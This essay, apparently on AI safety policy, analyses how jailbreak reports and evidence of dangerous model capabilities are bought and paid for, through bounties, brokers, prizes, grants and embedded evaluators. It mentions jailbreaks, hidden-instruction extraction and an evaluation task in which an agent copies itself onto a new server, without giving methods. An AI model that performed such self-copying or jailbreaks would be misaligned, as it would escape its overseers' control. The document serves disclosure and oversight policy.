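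These figures are for attacks on phones and similar devices, which an agency can use to read someone's messages. A jailbreak of a public chatbot does not give it that access, so a researcher cannot use these figures to estimate a jailbreak's price.

The best public prices for jailbreaks come from bounty programmes, though a programme's advertised maximum may not apply to jailbreaks. Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys findings about many companies' AI systems, advertises up to $15,000. But the June 2026 version of its *Program Scope* reserved that amount for extracting a model's weights. It offered $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $100 for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions.

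Records of completed payments would help sellers more than advertised maximums. Thirty days after a flaw is fixed, Google will automatically publish the report if it arrived in December 2026 or later and earned at least $10,000. Researchers can stay anonymous. People who find new flaws will be able to compare them with ones Google has bought, but the smaller awards that most people receive will remain private.

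### Brokers as repeat dealers

A broker can turn many one-off sellers into a single repeat seller. A finder may sell only once, but a broker makes hundreds of sales and would lose future business if it cheated either side. The Zero Day Initiative had 532 registered researchers in 2006 and bought 82 software vulnerabilities that year, according to Miller. Under the assumptions of the earlier reputation calculation, a broker of that size would lose by cheating if as few as one in about 740 sellers heard of it and left.

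The broker also knows what buyers want and can check a finding before offering it to them. These checks can be strict. SnoSoft, a high-end broker of the time, received about five submissions a day and completed one or two deals a month, or roughly 1% of submissions.

The Zero Day Initiative now belongs to the security company TrendAI. A researcher submits a finding, and the Zero Day Initiative makes an offer only after its staff have confirmed and graded it. The researcher still discloses first, as in Arrow's problem, but to a buyer with a reputation to protect. TrendAI uses the information to protect its own customers while the affected developer works on a patch, and releases no technical details until the developer has dealt with the flaw. In May 2026 TrendAI extended the programme to AI systems. *TrendAI expands bug bounty to cover AI vulnerabilities* (Tarre, 2026) reported the change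 after a hacking contest that paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws in AI and other software.

Even Zero Day Initiative, a broker, pays repeat sellers more. Its *Program Benefits* describes a scheme like an airline's frequent-flyer programme, in which researchers get one point for each dollar they earn. A researcher who collects 47,000 points in a year gets gold status for the next. Someone who makes a single $5,000 sale gets 5,000 points and may never use them.

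0DIN's process suits one-off sellers better because it gives them a price range before they disclose the full details. Under the terms of October 2026, the finder can start with a short summary that names the affected models. 0DIN replies within three business days, saying whether the finding is in scope and roughly what it would pay. The finder can then stop, or send the details for a check that normally takes up to two weeks. If the two sides agree, 0DIN pays within 30 days.

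It also pays for some duplicate reports. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within a week, they split the reward. For a low-severity flaw, the first person to report it gets the full amount, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. This makes the reward depend less on luck, which matters most to someone with a single finding.

0DIN's rewards are discretionary, and its terms let Mozilla use everything that people submit, apparently including findings that it rejects. A finder who sends full details therefore has to trust that 0DIN will pay in order to keep attracting researchers. If they don't reach an agreement, the finder must keep the finding confidential only during the two-week checking period, and can then approach someone else or publish. OpenAI's private biology programme requires much broader confidentiality.

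0DIN earns money by selling access to its findings. Anyone can see basic information in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed*, but only paying subscribers can see the prompts and the models' answers. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, large customers can also use nearly 500 automated tests based on findings that are not yet public. The model's developer, which is best able to fix a jailbreak, gets a free overview and may ask for the full report. The developer therefore does not have to pay, and the finder's reward depends largely on what other customers will pay for early warning.

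### When a broker profits from a leak

Selling early warnings can give a broker a bad incentive. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a private broker, which pays finders and warns only its subscribers, with a passive public clearing house, which pays nothing and warns everyone. The clearing house is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center.

One model of a vulnerability broker has a single flaw, which an honest finder and an attacker race to discover. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack. The broker is a monopolist and can leak the flaw after warning its subscribers. The leak makes non-subscribers easy to attack, so users will pay more to subscribe. Under the model's assumption about how losses vary between users, the broker earns most by setting a fee that only a third of them will pay.

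The table shows the results of their formulas for the values they use in their charts, assuming nobody finds the flaw without being paid to look. The units are arbitrary.

| Arrangement | Payment for a report | Loss when the attacker finds it first | Loss among users who get no warning | Subscription fees | Total cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house that pays nothing | 0 | 13.9 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |
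| Broker that leaks | 7.9 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| Broker that does not leak | 1.7 | 12.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| Public clearing house that pays | 6.4 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |

The broker that leaks pays finders the most. The reward encourages honest finders to search and discourages attackers, which nearly halves the losses from attackers who find a vulnerability first. But users lose more from leaks and subscription fees than they gain, and would be better off even with a clearing house that never receives a report. Kannan and Telang find the same result for almost all parameter values in their model.

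Forbidding leaks makes the broker slightly better than the passive clearing house in this example, but the broker then has less to sell and cuts its payment to finders from 7.9 to 1.7. The advantage disappears if people report flaws without payment often enough, which happens here once each side has about a 12% chance of coming across the flaw without effort. The public clearing house that pays finders has the lowest total cost of the four, 10.8, even though taxpayers spend about 2.4 on average on rewards.

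According to their stated policies, the Zero Day Initiative and 0DIN do not behave like the leaking broker in the theoretical model. 0DIN says it will publish a vulnerability in an AI model only when it no longer materially affects mainstream models. Both also compete with developers' own programmes, whereas the theoretical broker has no rivals. The theoretical model also assumes that users have to protect themselves, but a developer that fixes a hosted AI model protects all its users at once. These differences make the worst result less likely for AI.

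In other respects, the model overstates the benefits of private brokers. It assumes that the people at risk can protect themselves by buying a subscription. A company can pay to protect its own chatbot, but subscribing to a jailbreak feed would not have protected the victims of a biological attack. Private demand therefore understates what society should pay for such findings. A broker with hundreds of unpublished jailbreaks might also leak them by accident or sell one to a dishonest customer.

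### When buyers can resell

A finder who sells directly to several developers faces a different problem, because each buyer could become a competitor by reselling the information. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) studies a market in which only one seller has the information at first, buyers can resell it, and each sale is negotiated privately between two parties.

Suppose eight developers each value a jailbreak at $50,000, and each bargain splits the gain equally. If buyers can't resell the jailbreak, the finder earns $25,000 from each developer, or $200,000 in total. If they can, the price collapses after the first sale because the finder and the first buyer can both sell to the other seven.

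The collapse is easiest to calculate when one possible buyer remains. If v is the value of the information, λ is how often any two parties meet and r is the rate at which they discount the future, the price in Ali and colleagues' two-buyer example simplifies to

p = v/(2 + λ/r).

If the value is $50,000, meetings happen once a month and the discount rate is 10% a year, λ/r is 120 and the price is about $410. A seller who holds out for more risks losing the sale to the other holder, while a buyer who waits loses only a little time.

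Other developers would rather wait for this low price than buy first. The finder's best response is to name one developer as the first buyer and refuse to deal with the rest until that developer has bought. The named developer cannot get the jailbreak elsewhere, so it pays $25,000, and the others then pay almost nothing. The finder earns $25,000 instead of $200,000. Ali and colleagues prove that the finder cannot do better when everyone's behaviour depends only on who already has the information, not on past payments.

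The finder can earn more by taking payments in advance. Seven developers each pay $25,000 before anyone gets the jailbreak, and the finder then sells it to the eighth for $25,000. The seven get it soon afterwards for almost nothing more. Each is willing to pay early because only seven can, and the one left out has to pay the full price as the first buyer. The finder again earns $200,000, without a contract forbidding resale.

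This scheme depends on developers already believing that the jailbreak is real, so it suits a broker with a good record better than a stranger. A subscription is broadly similar, since 0DIN's customers pay for access before they know what the next findings will be.

The assumption about resale also doesn't fully fit AI developers, who are more likely to share a jailbreak with each other for safety than to sell it. Free sharing hurts the finder at least as much as resale, because the next developer can expect to get the jailbreak for free. A confidentiality agreement with the first developer would protect the finder's later sales but delay other developers' fixes.

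### One jailbreak, several developers

Jailbreaks that work on several models seem common. Of the 31 disclosures in 0DIN's public index, 29 are labeled "Multiple Model". 0DIN may prefer to buy or publish jailbreaks that affect several models, so the share among all jailbreaks could be much lower.

Such a jailbreak has several real customers when each developer must buy it to benefit. This may happen if each company faces its own losses and needs the exact prompt to test its own filters, and if earlier buyers keep the prompt secret. If one purchase will help all the developers, each is reluctant to buy because it hopes another will pay.

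Suppose the price is $20,000, the jailbreak is worth $50,000 to each developer, and the first buyer will share it with the rest. A single developer would always buy. With two developers that decide separately, each will pay with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between paying and waiting. The chance that neither pays is 16%. With eight developers, each pays only about 12% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 35%. In general, the chance is

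(P/V)^(n/(n−1)),

where P is the price, V is the value to each developer and n is the number of developers. This assumes that they have only one chance to buy and have not agreed whose turn it is. Repeated talks or a large developer with much more at stake would improve the finder's prospects.

The eight companies together would gain $400,000 from a $20,000 purchase, so they could set up a joint fund and pay $2,500 each. If all eight must agree, none can benefit without joining, but one slow or hostile company can block the purchase. If five are enough, some will wait for others to join.

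Annual contributions would avoid this dispute over each finding. Microsoft and Facebook funded a similar arrangement in 2013, the Internet Bug Bounty, to reward reports of flaws in software that many companies use. An AI fund could share findings only with its members to encourage companies to join, but this would leave non-members' users exposed, much as Kannan and Telang's broker does. It would be safer to warn every affected developer and collect contributions through industry body membership or regulation.

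A joint fund also replaces several buyers with one. It could offer $5,000 for a jailbreak that is worth $400,000 to its members, and the finder would have no one else to sell to. Members could prevent this by publishing the rewards in advance and letting someone outside the industry grade the reports.

### Paying when no developer will

A buyer of last resort would pay for serious findings that developers refuse or ignore. The nearest theoretical case is Kannan and Telang's model of a public clearing house that pays finders. In practice, a public body might first require the finder to give the developer 30 days to respond. If the developer declined to pay, the public body could test the finding, pay a posted reward and warn every affected company.

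Developers might then close their own bounties and leave taxpayers to pay. The public body could discourage this by charging developers for any findings they later use, though it would need legal powers to do so and might have trouble proving that a developer relied on a report. It could also pay somewhat less than developers' own programmes, so that finders go to it only when those programmes fail them.

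The public body would also receive many reports that others had rightly rejected, so it would need either refundable deposits or clear tests like those OpenAI uses for biological jailbreaks. Finders would have to trust the body to get flaws fixed, so it should be separate from any agency that uses flaws for attack.

Findings that nobody thought to list in the rules are the hardest to pay for. OpenAI's *safety bug bounty* has a category for harmful actions by its AI agents that the other categories do not cover, as long as the report shows "plausible and material harm". 0DIN invites people who are unsure whether a finding is in scope to send the model's name and a general description. Both programmes allow for unusual findings, but in each case the organisation that decides whether a finding qualifies also saves money by rejecting it.

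A fixed prize fund would remove the temptation to save money by refusing good reports. Each year, a developer, industry body or government could give an independent panel $500,000 and require it to spend the full amount on the most useful findings that no existing programme had rewarded. The panel could still choose badly. Unlike a loyalty scheme, the fund would pay as much for a newcomer's only discovery as for an equally useful one from a professional.

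Finders could not know in advance how much they would receive, because each award would depend on that year's other entries. The fund might pay $250,000 per finding in a year with two good findings, but only $10,000 in a year with fifty. Few people would spend weeks searching for such an uncertain award. The fund would suit someone who has already made an unexpected discovery and needs a reason to report it.

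## Paying for evidence that a model is dangerous

A developer that pays for a jailbreak report can fix the flaw, but evidence of a dangerous capability mostly gives it a reason to delay or restrict a product. The main beneficiaries are people who will never know they escaped harm, and few of them are the developer's customers.

### When the developer would rather not know

Suppose a biologist with early access to a model could spend $20,000 to gather evidence that it can coach untrained people through a hazardous procedure. If the developer acts on the evidence, the chance of a disaster costing $1 billion falls by one percentage point, so the evidence is worth $10 million to the public. But the developer would have to postpone the release for a few weeks and lose $1 million in profit.

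No price suits both sides, because the biologist needs at least $20,000 and the finding is worth minus $1 million to the developer. The developer could file the report and ignore it, but the finding would then be worth nothing to it at best, because keeping such a record carries legal risk. Yet society as a whole would gain $8.98 million if the biologist did the work and the developer acted on it.

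The public cannot easily pay the biologist directly. If ten million people each stand to gain $1, none of them has much reason to contribute, because each will be safer whether or not they pay. That leaves governments and donors to fund the payment.

However, the developer might pay for the biologist's silence, which could be worth up to $1 million if the biologist would otherwise go to a regulator. A biologist who asks for that money risks a charge of extortion, but a confidentiality clause signed before the work starts can secure the same silence without any threat.

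Legal liability can change the sign of the finding's value. If the developer would have to pay a share s of the damage from a disaster, then

value to the developer = s × $10 million − $1 million,

which is positive once s exceeds 10%. At 15%, the finding is worth $500,000 to the developer, and the biologist has something to sell. But 15% of a $1 billion disaster is $150 million. A start-up with only $50 million cannot pay more than 5% of the damage, so for that company the value falls back to minus $500,000.

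Developers may also want a reputation for careful testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz approves of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but worries that candidates may name a practice only to seem a good cultural fit. Wanting such a reputation gives a developer a reason to commission tests, but much less reason to welcome unsolicited reports from strangers.

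Even a developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous may not need to buy the evidence, because once the finder names the harmful task, the developer may be able to test the model itself. How much the finder gives away by naming the task depends on the cost of that test. If the developer's staff can check the claim in an afternoon by questioning the model, the finder has given away nearly everything. But if the evidence comes from a controlled trial that would cost $500,000 to repeat, the developer might pay a good part of that sum for the existing data.

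Publishing for credit, the finder's usual alternative, is also worse here, because it would tell attackers which model to use and for what, and the developer has no quick fix to release first. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal for a US government clearing house, points out that giving more outside researchers access makes it more likely that someone will discover a danger, but also increases the number of people who could reveal it. Gathering the evidence can also be a crime. Someone who prompts a model into inferring nuclear secrets may break US secrecy law, and confirming that a model can design a controlled substance may require making the substance.

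### Testing safeguards and measuring capabilities

To test safeguards, a researcher tries to get round the refusals and filters in the product as sold. To measure a capability, the researcher would ideally use a version without those protections and see how much it helps people. For example, 40 untrained people might attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, half with only a search engine and half with a search engine and the model. If three of the 20 people without the model succeed and nine of the 20 with it do, the difference is evidence of a dangerous capability.

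OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties pay for tests of safeguards. Winning OpenAI's reward proves that the protections failed, but not that the answers would help a novice more than a textbook would. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks does rate added capability, but only for a finder who has a jailbreak. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes, and they were also thinking of safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

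A bounty for capability measurements would be hard to design because a single alarming result can be due to chance. In the trial above, a gap that large in the model's favour would still appear about 4% of the time if the model made no difference. If 20 teams ran the same trial on harmless models, at least one would probably raise a false alarm. If the bounty covered only alarming results, its sponsor would pay for the false alarms and never receive the results of teams that found nothing, which are just as necessary for judging the risk.

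Access is another obstacle. An outsider with an ordinary account can only test the model with its safeguards on, and may conclude that it lacks an ability that the safeguards are blocking. The developer decides who may use a version without safeguards, so it can prevent an unwelcome finding by refusing access.

### Six ways to pay

Buyers of evidence about a model's capabilities have mostly paid for work or test materials, and seldom for results. The table compares six arrangements. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) have both offered money for new test tasks. DARPA is the US military's research agency, and the SEC is the US regulator of financial markets.

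| Arrangement | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who can suppress the result | Sums paid or offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation contract | Usually the developer | Carrying out the agreed tests | The developer, if the contract lets it | Fees are seldom public |
| Prize for a preset test | Developer, government or donor | Passing or winning | The organiser, if its rules allow | DARPA awarded $8.5 million to three teams in 2025 |
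| Bounty for test tasks | The evaluator | Delivering a task that meets its criteria | The evaluator | METR paid over $100,000 in all; AISI offered about £3,000 to £15,000 a task |
| Research grant | Government or donor | Approval of a proposal | The researcher, or a funder that reserves the right | AISI offered up to £200,000 a project |
| Government purchase | Taxpayers | Delivering the contracted work | The government | A £5 million UK contract |
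| Award to an insider | Government, usually out of penalties | A successful enforcement case | The agency can keep it confidential | The SEC has awarded over $2 billion, none of it known to be for an AI capability |

An **evaluation contract** can create a sale where none was possible before, because the developer agrees to pay before anyone knows the result. Suppose a clean result would be worth $400,000 to the developer in trust from customers, and a bad one would cost it $1 million. If it thinks a bad result has a 10% chance, the test is worth

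0.9 × $400,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $260,000.

With a 30% chance of a bad result, the test is worth minus $20,000 to the developer, who will not commission it. Developers therefore have the least reason to order a test when the model is most likely to be dangerous. A right to withhold bad results would make the developer more willing to commission the test, since a test with a 10% chance of a bad result would then be worth $360,000, but the public would learn much less from it. OpenAI has said that it offers to pay its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on what they find.

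**Prizes** work best when the capability is also useful. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that find and repair software flaws automatically, and the public results showed how well AI could do this. A prize for the most alarming biological result would be a bad idea, because it would pay people to make models better at causing harm. An organiser could use harmless stand-in tasks instead, as in the 40-person trial.

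With a **task bounty**, the finder sells a test for a dangerous capability rather than evidence that a model has it. The task might be to find the security flaws in a network or, for an agent, to copy itself onto a new server. A good task is useful to an evaluator whether or not the current model can do it, and the evaluator can use it again on the next model. This removes the negative-value problem, at least for the person who writes the task. A biologist who suspects that a model is too helpful could write a task to test this and sell the task.

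METR paid $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a ten-hour task earned $3,000 even if its author spent 60 hours writing and debugging it. AISI planned to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, so the same author might have received £6,000 to £12,000. Paying by development time benefits people who write short but difficult tasks, though it also rewards padding. AISI judged the quality of each task too.

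AISI also paid in stages. Applicants submitted a design, AISI gave those it selected £2,000 for computing costs, and it paid the full reward once a finished task met the criteria. This helped people who could not otherwise afford to build a task, but applicants still had to reveal their idea before AISI promised them anything, as in Arrow's problem. AISI also wanted to buy or license software that helps models use tools, since a model tested without it may look weaker than it is.

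AISI extended the first deadline of its scheme to December 2024 because interest was high. METR had closed its bounty to new submissions the month before. At METR's standard rate, the $100,000 it paid would have bought tasks that take a professional about 330 hours in total, which is a modest amount for measuring systems that improve every few months.

**Grants** suit expensive trials because researchers get money before they have a result. They are slower and less open to individuals. AISI's grants were for research organisations, so the biologist would have needed an employer willing to apply. Grants also pay for future work, so they are little use to someone who already has the evidence and wants a reward for it.

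**Government purchase** avoids the problem of the developer's loss, since the seller can deal with the government and needs only access from the developer. In the opening example, a public buyer could pay the biologist $100,000 for evidence worth $10 million to the public. In practice, governments have hired teams. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract for research and evaluations between the UK's science and technology department and Rethink Priorities UK, twice the original estimate. Eighteen bidders competed, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms, and quality counted for 70% of the score. A lone finder with one discovery has little chance in such a competition.

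An **award to an insider** would go to someone who has already seen the company's own results and so needs no access or trial. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and its largest award, in 2023, was about $279 million. But it pays only when someone has broken the law, and building a dangerous model is not in itself securities fraud. An employee might qualify if the company had lied to investors about the danger.

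A similar scheme tied to AI safety law would pay much less. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An award of 30 per cent would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may be less than the value of the shares an employee would give up by leaving. Basing awards on penalties also gives insiders a reason to wait until a small violation becomes a large one. A fixed award for evidence that an expert panel confirms would avoid both problems, but it would need another source of funding.

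### Sending one report to many parties

Evidence that is unwelcome to a developer may still be valuable to health agencies, security services and other companies. Several proposals would send reports to all of them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers as FLARE-AI, called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass each report to everyone affected. It borrowed from bug bounties, but its main proposals are more about access and coordination than money.

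FLARE-AI implements part of this in software. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and there was little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and accepts hazards that have not yet caused harm, so a dangerous capability would qualify. The finder can save the report privately or send it to selected developers, security agencies and public databases.

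This helps a finder who wants action, but it makes the report nearly impossible to sell, because every recipient gets the information at once. FLARE-AI, as its designers describe it, also includes no payment. A finder who hopes for a bounty would need to claim it before sending the report more widely, and the bounty's confidentiality rules might then forbid doing so. But no single recipient can suppress a report that ten others also have, and the dated copies could later prove who reported first if a public body decided to give awards.

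*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that developers, outside researchers and whistleblowers report dangerous capabilities to a US government office, which would sort the reports and pass them to the agencies best able to respond. In one of its scenarios, academics discover that a biological design tool can produce plausible viruses. They tell the tool's developer, and report to the office themselves if the developer doesn't pass the warning on. A defence laboratory confirms the result, and companies that make DNA to order learn to screen for sequences that do not resemble known pathogens. People other than the tool's developer provide nearly all the benefit.

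The proposal also asks developers to let people mark a report as being about a capability instead of a jailbreak. Developers could accept both kinds of report through one channel, since a finder may need a jailbreak to reach the capability, but different staff would have to evaluate each kind.

The office would cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The budget covers 15 staff, computer systems, outreach and training, but includes nothing for finders. The proposal mentions incentives for private disclosure in a footnote, and suggests agreements in which finders would share information in return for guarantees about how agencies use and protect it. That is a reasonable exchange for a company worried about trade secrets, but it does not pay independent researchers for their time. Ten $50,000 awards a year would add only about 6%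 to the budget.

The US government has not built the system. It would have started with an executive order that required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Who pays the evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with what Nolan's report in Fortune calls permanent access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes giving a team such as METR's ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

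Amodei argues for embedded evaluators partly because Anthropic decides what goes into its own lengthy safety reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators could check a company's practices directly, "at the level of nuts and bolts", as he puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would also have the access that outside finders lack.

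Amodei's outline of the plan defines the evaluators' access and duties but does not specify who would pay them. If the developer pays, the evaluators depend on the company they are judging. Suppose the work earns an evaluation firm a profit of $100,000 a year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the future contracts are worth $900,000 today. If an alarming report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the firm $180,000 on average, even though no single fee depends on the result.

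An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need fees from AI companies, but it still can't do its work unless they give it access to their models. METR, for example, has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. A developer could reduce an evaluator's worry about losing access by promising access for several years and letting someone else decide whether to end it.

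A legal duty to undergo testing would at least keep developers from skipping it when they expect bad results. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed state bills including Illinois's SB 315, and that Amodei now wants to go further. He wants compulsory outside testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and a government agency that can block a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

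Requiring audits creates steady work for evaluators, and the natural way to fund it is to charge developers. The developer in the earlier example, which saw a 30% chance of a bad result, would now have to pay for the test anyway. But if it can choose its own auditor, as companies generally do for their financial accounts, it can look for a lenient one.

An experiment on pollution audits suggests that this problem is serious and that better rules can reduce it. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some plants instead had auditors who were assigned at random, paid a flat fee from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the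 plants went on to pollute less. The changes were introduced together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because few teams are qualified, and judging a dangerous capability takes more interpretation than reading a pollution meter.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Fees from US national banks fund their main federal supervisor. But a bank cannot dismiss an examiner whose report it dislikes, and the examiner has the government's authority. An AI developer that selects its evaluators and can end the arrangement has much more power over them. An industry-wide levy that paid for evaluators chosen by a public body would be closer to the banking model.

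Control over publication matters as much as the fee. In November 2026, after an investigation with deep access to Anthropic, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research there. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", and writes that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

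The report is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, because METR published an alarming conclusion about a company whose cooperation it needed. But readers could not check some of the evidence. Redactions may protect trade secrets or keep dangerous details from attackers, and an outsider cannot tell whether they also spare the company embarrassment. An independent official who saw the full text could decide which redactions were justified. The same official could settle disputes between a hired evaluator and a developer over how severe a finding is. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found no clear procedure for resolving such disputes.

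Embedded evaluators could also help finders outside the company. If the biologist sent them the evidence, they could test the claim on a version of the model without safeguards and give an opinion from outside the developer's staff. They would still need a budget from someone other than the developer to pay the biologist for the evidence.
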